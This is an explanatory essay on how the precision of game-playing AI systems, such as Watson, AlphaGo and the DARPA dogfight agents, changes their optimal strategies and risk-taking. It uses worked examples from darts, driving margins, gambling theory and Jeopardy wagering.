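# How machine precision changes strategy and risk-taking in games

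## What precision and risk mean in play

Game-playing AI systems are programs that choose moves in board games, card games, quiz shows, video games and simulated combat. Many of them calculate odds, aim, react and randomise more exactly than people can, and this changes which strategies work for them and which risks are worth taking. In a practice game of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson bet $6,700 on one clue. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) calls the wager "highly aggressive" by human standards. In a simulated dogfight in 2020, a program flying an F-16 headed straight at its opponent with its gun firing and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

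The apparent boldness in the two cases had different sources. Watson's bet was based on a calculation of its chances of winning that was more precise than any contestant could make on stage. The fighter's attack worked because the program could keep its gun aimed at a very small target, and the fight took place in a simulator, where nobody could die.

### How the systems choose their moves

Search is the oldest method. The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on, as far ahead as time allows. It scores the position at the end of each line, then works backwards, assuming each side picks its best option. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched this way. Human experts wrote its scoring rules (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, *Leveling the Playing Field*, 2019).

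Go resisted this approach, because the game has far too many continuations and nobody could write a good rule for scoring an unfinished board. In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a position by playing the game out from it many times. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe the cycle. The program follows moves it has already examined, adds a new position at the end of that path, plays on from there to the end of the game (at random, in the simplest version) and credits the result to every move along the way. In the standard form it picks its path by taking, at each step, the move with the highest value of

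Q + C · √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average result of that move so far, n is the number of times the program has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position and C is a constant. The second term is large for moves with few trials, so the program keeps sampling neglected moves along with promising ones. When time runs out it plays the move with the best average. The basic version needs no knowledge beyond the rules, and it lifted Go programs from average amateur to advanced amateur strength.

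Watson's designers used play-outs more simply. They simulated the rest of the quiz many times from a given set of scores and counted how often Watson won. The fraction of wins estimates Watson's win probability, which they also call equity.

A reinforcement learning system does most of its learning before the match. Over many practice games, it adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The designers decide what earns reward. Suppose a win earns +1 and a loss −1. If p is the win probability and there are no draws, the expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which rises only when p rises. The margin of victory doesn't affect the reward, so a line of play that wins 51% of the time has a higher expected reward than one that wins 50%, even if it looks alarming.

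Game-playing systems often practice against themselves. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined self-play with Monte Carlo tree search and lessons from human games; its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the human games (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

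A recent agent for Generals.io, an online strategy game in which two armies search for each other's base under fog, shows how little a designer now has to supply. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) started from a network with random settings, gave it no human games and rewarded only the final win or loss. A random player almost never finds the enemy base, so they first placed the two bases a few steps apart and moved them further apart as the agent improved. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

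These procedures have no equivalent of custom or fear, so they evaluate a move that every teacher forbids in the same way as a textbook move. In training, for example, AlphaGo Zero kept human conventions only where they won. According to its lead researcher David Silver, whose account is reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the program found the corner openings that people have refined over many centuries, then discarded some of them for others that nobody knew.

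Game-playing programs do pick up human habits when designers build them in. Deep Blue's scoring rules contained some, and so did the professional games that AlphaGo studied. But these habits tend to fade over long training. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) reports that agents for the board game Diplomacy modeled human players poorly after self-play, even when they had started from human games. It proposes keeping the search close to recorded human play. This matters more in some games than in others. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that self-play from scratch works very well in two-player games where one side must lose, but badly when a player needs the cooperation of people whose conventions it has never encountered.

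Designers also build caution into a program as a number. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a Lockheed Martin dogfighting agent that lost reward for flying too low. One of its components also lost reward for coming too close from behind, though the designers meant that penalty to stop it overshooting its target. Two other components had no such penalty and no reward for getting behind the opponent, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head on. Watson's designers found that betting purely on expected win probability took what they call "a frightening amount of risk", so they added a penalty and a limit to the formula.

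### Calculation, execution, randomisation

Precision here means how exactly a player does any of three jobs, and a system can be superhuman at one and ordinary at another.

Calculation means working out odds and values. Watson calculated its wagers, and the confidence it needed before buzzing, more precisely than a person can in live play.

Execution is aim and timing, and execution error is the difference between the action a player intends and the action that results. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron Systems, explained in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* that the company's agent, which won the 2020 dogfighting contest, needed to keep its opponent inside a one-degree cone. Bell told Aviation Today (2020) that the network's controls were smooth and fast enough to sustain that targeting.

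Randomisation means choosing actions at random with set frequencies, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to play each move a third of the time, but people who try to do this by feel drift into patterns. Watson sometimes chose its final bet at random from a range of nearly equal bets, to make its logic harder for opponents to infer.

### Three things called risk

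Watson's designers distinguished two measures of risk, volatility and downside risk. Volatility is how widely the results of a choice vary. If a right answer leaves the win probability at R, a wrong answer leaves it at W, and the chance of being right is p, the standard deviation is (R − W) · √(p(1 − p)). Downside risk is how much lower a player's win probability would be after a wrong answer with the actual bet than after a wrong answer with the smallest legal bet.

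The results of a play can scatter widely even when the play has no downside. Suppose a *Jeopardy!* player has just under half the leader's score when the last clue before the final round comes up. Staying silent means certain defeat, because the leader can then protect the lead through the final round. Trying to answer may rescue the game or fail, but the player has no win probability left to lose. A play with little scatter in dollars can also have a real downside. Suppose a leader enters the final round with $20,000 against a rival's $9,900. Betting nothing guarantees the win, since the rival can reach only $19,800. Betting $500 hardly changes the score, but a wrong answer leaves the leader with $19,500, which the rival can beat.

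Physical danger is a separate kind of risk, and most games have none. In the dogfighting simulator, an aircraft lost health only from the opponent's gun or from descending below 1,000 feet. Under those rules a head-on pass is a good bet for whoever aims better. In real flight, the same manoeuvre can carry a low risk of losing the fight and a high risk of killing the winner. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose the engine. Fighter pilots in training normally stay 500 feet apart and may not face off directly.

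A player's risk profile is how much chance of a bad outcome the player accepts, for what gain, and how that changes with the situation. An accurate player fails less often at a given manoeuvre, so it may seem to have a bigger appetite for risk when it only has better odds. Machines also don't always choose the riskier option. TD-Gammon, an IBM backgammon program of the early 1990s that learned by self-play, chose a safer play for certain opening rolls over the riskier one then in favour, and Canaan and colleagues note that its choice is now standard.

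### Out of reach, or only avoided

A strategy is out of human reach if it works only with precision or speed that people do not have. People could carry out other strategies but avoid them because of habit, training rules, fear of loss or lack of calculation. A match result alone is not enough to tell the two kinds of strategy apart, because the machine wins in both cases.

If people later adopt a machine's strategy, that is a sign that it doesn't require machine precision. Libratus, a program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017, made bets many times the size of the pot. Good players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players. According to Noam Brown, who led the work, these bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games, which suggests that people could always have made them well enough to profit.

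The clearest case of avoidance comes from Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert whose account Dharna and colleagues collected. In a version of the game that allows no talking, Meta's program Diplodocus played Germany with an early fleet. Fleets defend Germany badly, so the opening collapses if France attacks, but most players controlling France did not attack. The opening doesn't require fast reactions or difficult calculation. Zijlstra adopted part of the program's style, fleeing to safe regions when attacked, but avoided the full opening, which he called "uncomfortably committal". He suspects that it would improve experienced players' average results, including his own, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game that he would otherwise have done well in. So people's failure to adopt a strategy does not prove that they cannot use it.

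Adoption can also mislead in the other direction, because people may copy the form of a machine's strategy and get less out of it than the machine does. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fates of stones in different parts of the board are linked in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Since AlphaGo, professionals have left more of the board unresolved than their predecessors did, at levels close to those of the engines. Yet in balanced positions their errors climb steadily through the late middlegame, while the engines' errors seem to stay low. Professionals began leaving more of the board unresolved after 2008, when Go programs were still weaker than they were, so AlphaGo cannot account for all of the change.

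The other sign is whether the strategy still works when someone slows the machine down or makes its aim less accurate. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) acknowledges that the main criticism of its fighting-game agents was their reaction time, which was 33 milliseconds compared with more than 200 for people. *At Human Speed* (2018) studied the same game with a delay imposed on the agent.

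*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested three styles of play against professional players, with the agent delayed by an average of 230 milliseconds, the reaction time of professionals in that game. The aggressive version won 11–1, the balanced one lost 5–7 and the defensive one tied 5–5. The exact gaps mean little with so few games, but the aggressive version did not need faster reflexes than the professionals to win.

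Delaying a machine's reactions removes only one of its advantages. Canaan and colleagues cite a critic of OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2. The program reacted in a humanlike 200 milliseconds but still interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people. A system trained at full speed may also fail under a sudden delay because its timing is now wrong, whereas one that trains with the delay can look for whatever works best at that speed. Training with the delay is therefore a fairer test of whether a strategy needs the speed.

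### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show exactly how the best choice changes as accuracy improves, but only for players who fit its assumptions. Records of human play contain thousands of real decisions, but not what the players knew. *Jeopardy!* archives list the bets but include almost nothing about how confident contestants felt, so Tesauro and colleagues could put bounds on how much betting errors hurt human contestants on average, but could not grade individual bets.

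Matches show that a machine wins under given conditions, but not why. Canaan and colleagues list the ways in which the two sides differ, including what each can see, how quickly and precisely each can act, how much each has practised, and whether fear or fatigue affects it. They conclude that no match is completely fair. The F-16 pilot who lost to Heron's agent flew with a virtual-reality headset, which Bell acknowledged was a handicap. People also tend to infer general competence from one strong performance, though a program that beats every Go champion may be unable to play well on a board of another size. Researchers can impose limits to test one advantage at a time, but the other advantages remain.

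Physical trials include errors that simulators leave out. Lockheed Martin's agent received the position and speed of both aircraft without any sensor noise. Even so, Pope and colleagues found that differences of about one part in a million between graphics processors, compounding 50 times a second, sometimes turned a win into a loss. Real hardware adds far larger errors. But trials with real machines are few, and their safety rules may forbid the manoeuvres being studied.

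People or programs can deliberately attack a strong system by searching for situations it handles badly. Such attacks can prove that a weakness exists without showing how often an ordinary opponent would encounter it. In experiments on language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, researchers can change one detail of a gamble and repeat the choice hundreds of times. But these models learned largely from human writing, and the money at stake is often imaginary, so their choices are weak evidence about a system that learned only by winning and losing.

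## Theory of how accuracy changes the best risk to take

An accurate player can go closer to danger than an inaccurate one and still have fewer accidents. *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* uses the example of soccer penalties. A shot close to the post is harder to save, and an experienced player can aim there because the ball usually lands near its target. A novice who aims at the same spot often hits the post or misses the goal, and does better by aiming nearer the middle.

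### How close to pass a hazard

A short calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a driver is cutting a corner past a wall and has to choose how far from it to aim. Call that distance m. Each metre of distance costs g, in lost time for example, and a crash costs C. The car's actual path scatters around the intended one in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation s, which is the driver's execution error. The driver crashes when an error towards the wall is larger than m. The probability of that is Q(m/s), where Q is the area under the upper tail of the normal curve. The expected cost of a pass is therefore

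g·m + C·Q(m/s)

Moving the path slightly outwards costs g per metre. It saves (C/s)·φ(m/s) per metre in expected crashes, where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the curve. The cheapest margin is the one at which the cost and the saving are equal, so φ(m/s) = g·s/C. Solving for m gives

m* = s·√(2 ln(C/(g·s·√(2π))))

The formula holds as long as C is larger than g·s·√(2π). Below that, the loss from a crash is too small to justify any margin.

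If g = 1 and C = 100, a crash is as bad as 100 metres of extra margin. A rough driver, with an error of 0.5 m, should aim 1.48 m from the wall and will hit it on about 0.15% of passes. An exact driver, with an error of 0.05 m, should aim 0.18 m from the wall, about an eighth of the distance, and will hit it on about 0.013% of passes, about a twelfth as often.

Both drivers assign the same penalty to a crash. Measured in standard deviations, the more precise driver leaves more room, 3.7 compared with 3.0 for the other driver, because each standard deviation of room is only 5 cm for the more precise driver.

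This all assumes that the drivers know their own error. Suppose the true error is double what each assumed, perhaps because the road is wet, and neither leaves a wider margin. The exact driver's crash chance rises about 260-fold, to 3.4%, and the rough driver's rises about 45-fold, to 6.9%. Each margin is now half as many standard deviations wide as before. The exact driver's chance rises by the larger multiple because that driver's margin was more standard deviations wide to begin with, and the tail of a normal curve thins out faster and faster with distance from the centre.

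The exact driver is still the safer of the two here, but only because doubling a small error leaves a fairly small error. A mistake of fixed size is much worse for the exact driver. If the wall is 20 cm closer than both drivers believe, the rough driver hits it on about 0.5% of passes, while the exact driver, who meant to leave 18 cm, hits it on about 63%.

Most of this damage comes from the wrong estimate rather than the lost accuracy. An exact driver who knew that the error had doubled to 10 cm would move out to 35 cm and crash on only 0.03% of passes. Accurate knowledge of its own errors and surroundings therefore matters more to a precise player than to a rough one, because the precise player has given up the spare room that would have absorbed a mistake. Practice corrects the estimate only if it takes place in the conditions that cause the extra error. In those conditions the driver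 crashes once in 30 passes and will soon notice the problem. On a dry track the same driver would crash about once in 7,800 passes, so a few hundred clean runs there would give no warning.

The model is deliberately simple. Researchers who study human movement use a more general version, in which the reward can depend in any way on where the movement ends. In *Optimizing motor decision-making through competition with opponents*, for example, the best aim point is the one with the highest average reward, given that the player's movements land around it with normally distributed error.

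### Where to aim at a dartboard

Darts is a good test of this idea because the board's layout determines the penalty for a miss. The highest-scoring target is the triple 20, worth 60 points, but it is only 8 mm deep and its neighbours are the 1 and the 5. The triple 19 is worth 57, and its neighbours are the 3 and the 7. A thrower who always hits the target should aim for the triple 20, but one who often misses sideways may do better aiming for the triple 19 because its neighbours score more.

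Tibshirani, Price and Taylor showed in *A Statistician Plays Darts* (2011) that aiming for the triple 20, as most players do whatever their skill, is not always the best strategy. Their method estimates a thrower's spread from the scores of about 50 darts aimed at the bullseye, then draws a personal map of the best places to aim. According to figures from a popular article by Tibshirani, reported in The Conversation, players accurate to within 5 mm should aim at the triple 20, those accurate to within 25 mm at the triple 19, and those accurate only to 60 mm a little below and to the left of the centre. A poor player who aims at the triple 20 averages 10.2 points a dart, less than the 12.8 from throwing at random.

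Later calculations agree. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, computed the average score for every aim point for spreads from 1 mm to 15 cm. When the error is the same in all directions, the best aim stays in the triple 20 until the standard deviation reaches 1.6 cm, at which about half the darts land within 1.8 cm of the target. As the spread grows further, the best aim jumps to the triple 19, near the bottom of the board, and then moves in an arc through the 7 and the 16 towards the bullseye.

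The direction of the error also matters. If the sideways error is twice the vertical error, the jump comes when the vertical error is only 0.9 cm. If the vertical error is larger, which is probably more common because of the throwing motion, the triple 20 remains the best target for longer, and the best target then jumps a second time, to the 11 on the left of the board.

The best aim can therefore move a long way after a tiny change in accuracy. But a player near the jump loses almost nothing by choosing the wrong triple, because the two give the same average score at a spread of 1.6 cm. The loss grows as the player's spread moves away from that value. Choosing the best aim instead of always throwing at the triple 20 gains at most 7.5 points per three darts. At a spread of about 6 cm, the best aim is hardly better than the bullseye.

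These results assume that errors are normally distributed, with the same distribution for every target. Professionals don't quite fit this assumption because they practise some targets far more than others, so Haugh and Wang (2020) had to estimate a separate spread for each of the main targets in *Play Like the Pros?*. Beginners are also hard to model, because their accuracy changes as they play. *Darts Analysis* (2025) studied an amateur tournament in which many players had little or no experience. Players commonly aimed for the 20 or the 19, although the bullseye is the better choice for someone with poor control.

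Greater accuracy also helps a player who changes nothing else. *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (2021) varied one player's execution error in a model of a rally while keeping the opponent's error average. The player's chance of winning the rally was far above 50% with almost no error, about 50% with average error, and below 50% with more than average error. So a machine that aims better and wins more may be executing an ordinary strategy well.

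### When the score reverses the choice

In the examples so far, the player wants the best average result. A player who only wants to win should sometimes accept a worse average, depending on the score.

Suppose a player has one move left and two options. The safe option gains 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The gamble gains 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. If the player is d points behind, the probability of winning is Φ((μ − d)/σ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the chosen option's gain and Φ is the area under the standard normal curve up to that value.

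| Position before the last move | Chance of winning with the safe option | Chance of winning with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points behind | 0.6% | 25% |
| 7 points behind | 16% | 32% |
| 5 points behind | 50% | 37% |
| Level | 99.4% | 50% |
| 10 points ahead | almost 100% | 75% |

A player of fixed skill who wants to win should gamble when more than about 5.8 points behind and otherwise take the safe option. At ten points behind, the safe option almost never wins, because even a good result from it isn't enough. Gambling when ten points ahead would give up a quarter of the player's wins for no benefit. A player who wanted to maximise expected score would always take the safe option.

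Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, extends the calculation to games with many plays left. If the plays are independent and there are enough of them, the final difference in score is roughly normal, and the best strategy is the one with the highest value of

Z = (μ − μ_opp)/√(σ² + σ_opp²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the team's score and μ_opp and σ²_opp are those of its opponent. An underdog has a negative Z, and more variance brings it closer to zero. For a favourite, more variance makes a positive Z smaller.

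In Skinner's basketball example, a team that makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its three-point shots plays a team that makes 55% of its two-pointers. Switching entirely to three-pointers lowers the weaker team's expected score by 10% and raises the variance by about 90%. The switch is worth making once the team trails by more than about 0.39 points per remaining possession, or about 8 points with 20 possessions left.

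In American football the sacrifice can be much larger. Suppose a team can choose a run that gains 3 yards with 90% success, a short pass that gains 10 yards with 25% success, or a long pass that gains 50 yards with 2% success. The long pass gains an average of one yard, compared with 2.7 for the run. Yet under Skinner's rule, the team should choose the long pass once it needs more than about 4.9 yards per play. The rule is less reliable for the long pass than for the other options because it is an approximation built for many plays, and the team usually needs the long pass to work only once.

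The expected lead grows in proportion to the number of plays, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. In a long game, the better side can therefore mostly ignore variance and choose the plays with the best average, while the underdog benefits from a shorter game. Skinner warns that a play becomes less effective as the defence gets used to it, which makes the boundaries between plays less sharp and favours a mixture.

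Accuracy therefore has two opposing effects on how a player takes risks. It allows smaller margins, which look reckless, but it also tends to put the player ahead, and a player who is ahead should usually avoid gambles. A machine that passes 18 cm from a wall and then gives up points to protect a lead may be following the same rule in both cases.

Professional darts players gain little by adapting their strategy to the opponent's score. In the standard game, each player starts on 501 and subtracts what each dart scores. The first to reach exactly zero wins, and the last dart must land in a double (the outer ring) or the centre of the bullseye, which is worth 50. Haugh and Wang compared the strategy that finishes in the fewest turns on average with one that also depends on the opponent's score. Using the 2019 records of the top 16 professionals, they found that taking the opponent's score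 into account added only 0.2–0.6% to the chance of winning a single game, and up to 2.3% over a best-of-35 match.

The effect occurs mostly near the end of a game. In one of Haugh and Wang's hypothetical cases, a professional needs 50 and has one dart left in the turn. If the opponent also needs 50, the player should aim at the centre of the bullseye, which gives a 46.8% chance of winning the game. Any defensive throw lowers that chance by 15–20%, because the opponent will probably finish on the next turn. If the opponent needs 150, the player should aim at the single 10 instead, to leave an easier finish on the double 20. The bullseye is just as hard to hit as in the first case, but aiming at it now lowers the chance of winning by 1.8%.

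### Bold play in unfavourable games

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a game they called red-and-black, in which a gambler makes even-money bets and tries to reach a target before going broke. Their classical result is that if each bet is more likely to lose than to win, the gambler can do no better than bold play, which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If the bets are favourable and there is a minimum stake, the best strategy is timid play, staking the minimum every time.

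Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, gives formulas for both. Let p be the chance of winning each bet and q = 1 − p. A gambler who starts with x dollars, wants to reach a dollars and bets one dollar at a time succeeds with probability

((q/p)^x − 1)/((q/p)^a − 1)

A gambler with $50 wants to reach $100. Bold play stakes the full $50 on a single bet, so it succeeds with probability p. At p = 0.49, bold play succeeds 49% of the time and one-dollar bets only 12%. At p = 0.51, the figures are 51% and 88%. A player who raises p from 0.49 to 0.51 by calculating or aiming slightly better should therefore switch from staking everything to staking as little as possible.

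This is because every unfavourable bet loses money on average, in proportion to the stake. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* that if a gambler can finish only at zero or at the target, the chance of success falls linearly as the expected total wagered rises. Bold play keeps that total low. With favourable bets, more wagering helps, and small stakes let the gambler wager a lot in total with little risk of going broke before reaching the target.

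A similar pattern holds with two players. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) in which the disadvantaged player bets boldly and the advantaged player bets timidly.

The size of a bet does not always reveal a player's attitude to risk. An unfavourable game has infinitely many optimal strategies besides bold play, and some include small bets. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a gambler who has 15/32 of the target can stake all of it or only 1/32 of the target, and both bets are optimal. An observer would call the first bet reckless and the second careful, although both give the same chance of reaching the target.

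### Breakpoints

The best choice can change abruptly because winning depends only on who finishes ahead, not by how much. Early in a game, future play is so uncertain that one point barely changes the win probability. Near the end, little uncertainty is left, and a single point can make a win possible, certain or impossible. A score at which that happens is a breakpoint. For example, half the leader's total is a breakpoint for a *Jeopardy!* player who is behind before the final round.

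Precision makes the switch from the safe option to the gamble more abrupt. If the safe option for the player with one move left has a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 2, it wins 99.4% of the time at a deficit of 4.5 points. At a deficit of 5.5 points it wins 0.6% of the time, while the gamble wins 36%. A precise player should therefore switch within a single point, while a less precise player has a wide range of deficits in which the two options are about equally good. The precise player's switch may look erratic to someone watching. Watson's thresholds for buzzing and betting also shifted with the score.

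In gambling theory, breakpoints can appear even where the rules look smooth. Suppose a casino's maximum stake is somewhere between a quarter and a third of the gambler's target. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2004) explains why a gambler with slightly less than half the target can do better by betting very slightly less than the limit. After losing the full stake, the gambler would fall just short of the target even with three wins in a row, but losing the smaller stake leaves enough for three wins to suffice. When wins are rare, needing three instead of four greatly improves the chance of success, so the reduction is worth making. Schweinsberg proved that whenever the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, there is some position in which the gambler should hold back like this. When the limit is exactly one third, one quarter and so on, bold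 play (always staking as much as possible without overshooting the target) remains optimal.

Wang and colleagues found something similar in the game without a limit. They plotted the gambler's best possible chance of success against their current money and showed that the curve is a fractal, with the same jagged pattern repeating at every scale. The curve rises steeply at one half of the target, and at every quarter, eighth and smaller binary fraction. Falling just short of one of these amounts therefore lowers the chance of success by a lot, even when little money is missing. A neural network can't represent such a curve exactly, so a reinforcement learning program that uses one may misjudge positions near these amounts even after long training. A program that calculates the remaining possibilities one by one doesn't have this problem.

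### What research on human choices predicts

People might choose differently because of how they feel about losses. The standard account is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size (loss aversion), and misweigh probabilities. According to *Aberrant decision-making as a risk factor for falls in aging*, the theory was meant to explain why people seek risk when there is a small chance of a gain, as in gambling, and avoid it when there is a small chance of a loss, as in buying insurance.

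If a player cares only about winning or losing the game, prospect theory leads to the same choice as maximising win probability. There are only two outcomes, so a higher chance of winning is still preferable however the player distorts the probabilities. The predictions differ when the player treats points or dollars as gains and losses in themselves.

Suppose the player who is ten points behind with one move left weighs each lost point twice as heavily as each gained point. Measured from the current score, the safe option is worth about +5 to this player and the gamble about −6. Measured from a tied score, they are worth about −10 and −22. Either way, the player chooses the safe option and wins 0.6% of the time, while the gamble would win 25% of the time. The gamble requires no special skill, so people could take it but avoid it.

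Prospect theory can also predict that a player who is behind will gamble, because it assumes that each further point of loss hurts less than the one before. Whether the player gambles depends on whether this effect is stronger than the one that favors caution. A better way to separate the two theories is to keep the deficit fixed and change the time remaining. Skinner's basketball team, ten points down, should shoot three-pointers with 20 possessions left and two-pointers with 40 left. A player who weighs only the points gained and lost has no reason to switch. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) also points out that the strategy with the highest expected score need not be the one most likely to win.

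Experiments on physical movement give a more mixed picture of how people handle risk than loss aversion alone would suggest. In one task, people reach quickly for a touch screen that shows a reward circle partly overlapped by a penalty circle. How far they should aim from the penalty depends on their own error, as it does for the driver and the wall. People's choices came close to the optimum, which suggests that they can allow for their own inaccuracy without calculating anything. However, *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* argues that such studies are not very sensitive tests of whether people know their own error.

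In other tasks people do worse, sometimes because they take too much risk. *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off* asked people to choose between a movement that took a fixed effort and one whose effort was left to chance. Most accepted a higher average effort when the gamble was more variable, and a minority avoided the variation.

People who become more accurate with practice may still not adopt the strategy that best suits their accuracy. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, gave people a timing task in which the best moment to aim for depended on how variable their responses were. Over 2,250 trials the participants became more accurate and scored more points, but they kept aiming too riskily or too cautiously for their accuracy. Ota, Shinya and Kudo concluded that people have a limited ability to compute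 the best plan, and that seeing their scores does little to improve it.

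## Watson's bets compared with those of human contestants

*Jeopardy!* allows a direct comparison of human and machine risk-taking, because contestants state their bets in dollars and fans have recorded thousands of them. Three players compete over two rounds of 30 clues. One player picks a clue, the host reads it aloud, and the first to buzz in after that may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, while a wrong answer subtracts it and gives the other players a chance to answer, called a rebound.

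Three of the 60 clues are Daily Doubles, one in the first round and two in the second. Only the player who picked the clue may answer it, after betting any amount from $5 up to their whole score, or up to a fixed limit if their score is low. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, all three players see the category, write down a secret bet and then answer the same clue. The player with the highest total wins that amount in dollars. Second place pays only $1,000 more than third, so in an ordinary game there is little reason to play for it.

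### How Watson set a bet

According to Tesauro in *Watson's wagering strategies*, a Daily Double bet depends on how likely the player is to answer correctly and how much a given bet would change the player's chance of winning the game after a right or wrong answer. Watson estimated each with a separate model.

The first model estimated Watson's chance of answering a Daily Double correctly from its results on earlier clues in the same category. IBM had tested Watson on thousands of old categories containing Daily Doubles, so the model could base its estimate on how often Watson had answered the Daily Double correctly after the same number of right and wrong answers. The highest estimate was 75%, for a category in which Watson had answered all four earlier clues correctly.

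The second model was a neural network that estimated Watson's probability of winning from the three scores and the remaining clues. It learned from millions of simulated games between Watson and two artificial contestants, whose behavior IBM had modeled on about 3,000 real episodes. The simulator randomly determined whether each player buzzed and answered correctly, at realistic rates, without using actual questions. Even this simple simulator was accurate. Before Watson played 55 practice games against former champions, it predicted that Watson would win 72% of them, and Watson won 71%.

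Watson combined the two models in one formula:

E(bet) = p·V(S + bet) + (1 − p)·V(S − bet)

Here p is the chance of a right answer, S is Watson's current score and V is the win probability that the network gives for the new score. The program calculated E for every legal bet and looked for the highest value. In the practice games it considered only bets in multiples of $100, to save time.

In the practice game in which Watson bet $6,700, it had $11,000 and its two opponents had $4,200 each. Watson had just answered four clues in the category correctly, so its confidence, p, was 75%, for which the formula gave a bet of about $9,300. It would have given the minimum of $5 at 45% confidence and the full $11,000 at 85%.

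The best bet changes this much because V was nearly a straight line over this range of scores. If V had been exactly straight, Watson should have bet everything whenever p was above 50% and the minimum whenever p was below 50%. But each additional thousand dollars of lead raised V slightly less than the one before, so the best bet at 75% was large but less than the whole score.

To bet well, a player therefore needs good estimates of both their own accuracy and the position. Tesauro and colleagues measured the value of each in simulation. An earlier version of Watson, which used sensible rules of thumb that ignored its confidence, won 61% of games. The neural network raised this to 64% with the same accuracy estimate for every Daily Double, and to 67% with a separate estimate for each category. This is a large gain for a decision Watson faced only once or twice a game.

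### Why Watson bet less than the formula advised

Watson bet $6,700 instead of $9,300 because its designers thought the formula too risky and did not fully trust it. They noted that the neural network might value a position wrongly, that the simulator used to train it might not match how people play, and that the confidence estimates might be off because IBM had only a limited number of old categories to test them on. Choosing the highest of many estimates makes such errors more harmful, because overestimated bets are more likely to be chosen.

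They therefore subtracted a penalty proportional to the bet's volatility and capped its downside risk. In this case, a wrong answer would have left Watson with $1,700 after a $9,300 bet, but with $4,300 after the $6,700 bet, still $100 ahead of both opponents. In later simulations, this protection lowered Watson's win probability by 0.2 percentage points, from 76.6% to 76.4%, but improved its chances after a wrong answer by more than 10 points.

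Across all Daily Doubles, Watson's risk controls cut the average risk of a bet from 16.4% to 11.3% and lowered the chance of winning a game by only 0.3 percentage points. Near the end of a game, the network tended to bet too much because it underestimated the chance of building an unbeatable lead. In some of those positions, the cap on downside risk raised Watson's expected win probability.

IBM also changed the goal of Watson's betting for the televised 2011 match against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. After a long debate, the team decided to count second place as half a win. Under that rule, Watson should make a big bet instead of a safer one only if the big bet added more to its chance of finishing first than to its chance of finishing third.

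The designers also overruled the calculation in Final Jeopardy, partly because they did not want Watson to look foolish. Suppose the leader has $15,000 and the second player has $10,500. The leader normally bets $6,001, which is enough to win by a dollar if the second player bets everything and both are right. But a wrong answer leaves the leader with $8,999. If the second player bets no more than $1,500, they keep at least $9,000 and win whenever the leader is wrong. A leader who expects this small bet can bet less than $3,000 and win whatever happens, since the second player can finish with at most $12,000.

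In some positions of this kind, Watson's calculation favoured the small bet for the leader. If the second player bets big after all and answers correctly, a leader who made the small bet can lose despite also answering correctly. Tesauro and colleagues feared such an "embarrassing loss" and doubted that their model of human betting was accurate enough to justify the risk, so they made Watson place the standard bet in the first series of practice games. The position came up five times in that series, and the opponent never made the small bet, so the designers' caution was right on those occasions.

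### What contestants bet

To compare Watson with people, Tesauro and colleagues studied the last Daily Double in more than 2,200 archived episodes. They chose the last one because having no later Daily Doubles to simulate made it easier to estimate how the game would have gone after a different bet.

| Player who found the last Daily Double | Average human bet | Average recommended bet | Win probability lost per bet |
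|---|---|---|---|
| In the lead | $2,590 | $5,380 | 0.9 to 2.2 points |
| Behind | $3,120 | $6,970 | 4.8 to 5.5 points |
| All players | $2,870 | $6,220 | 2.9 to 4.0 points |

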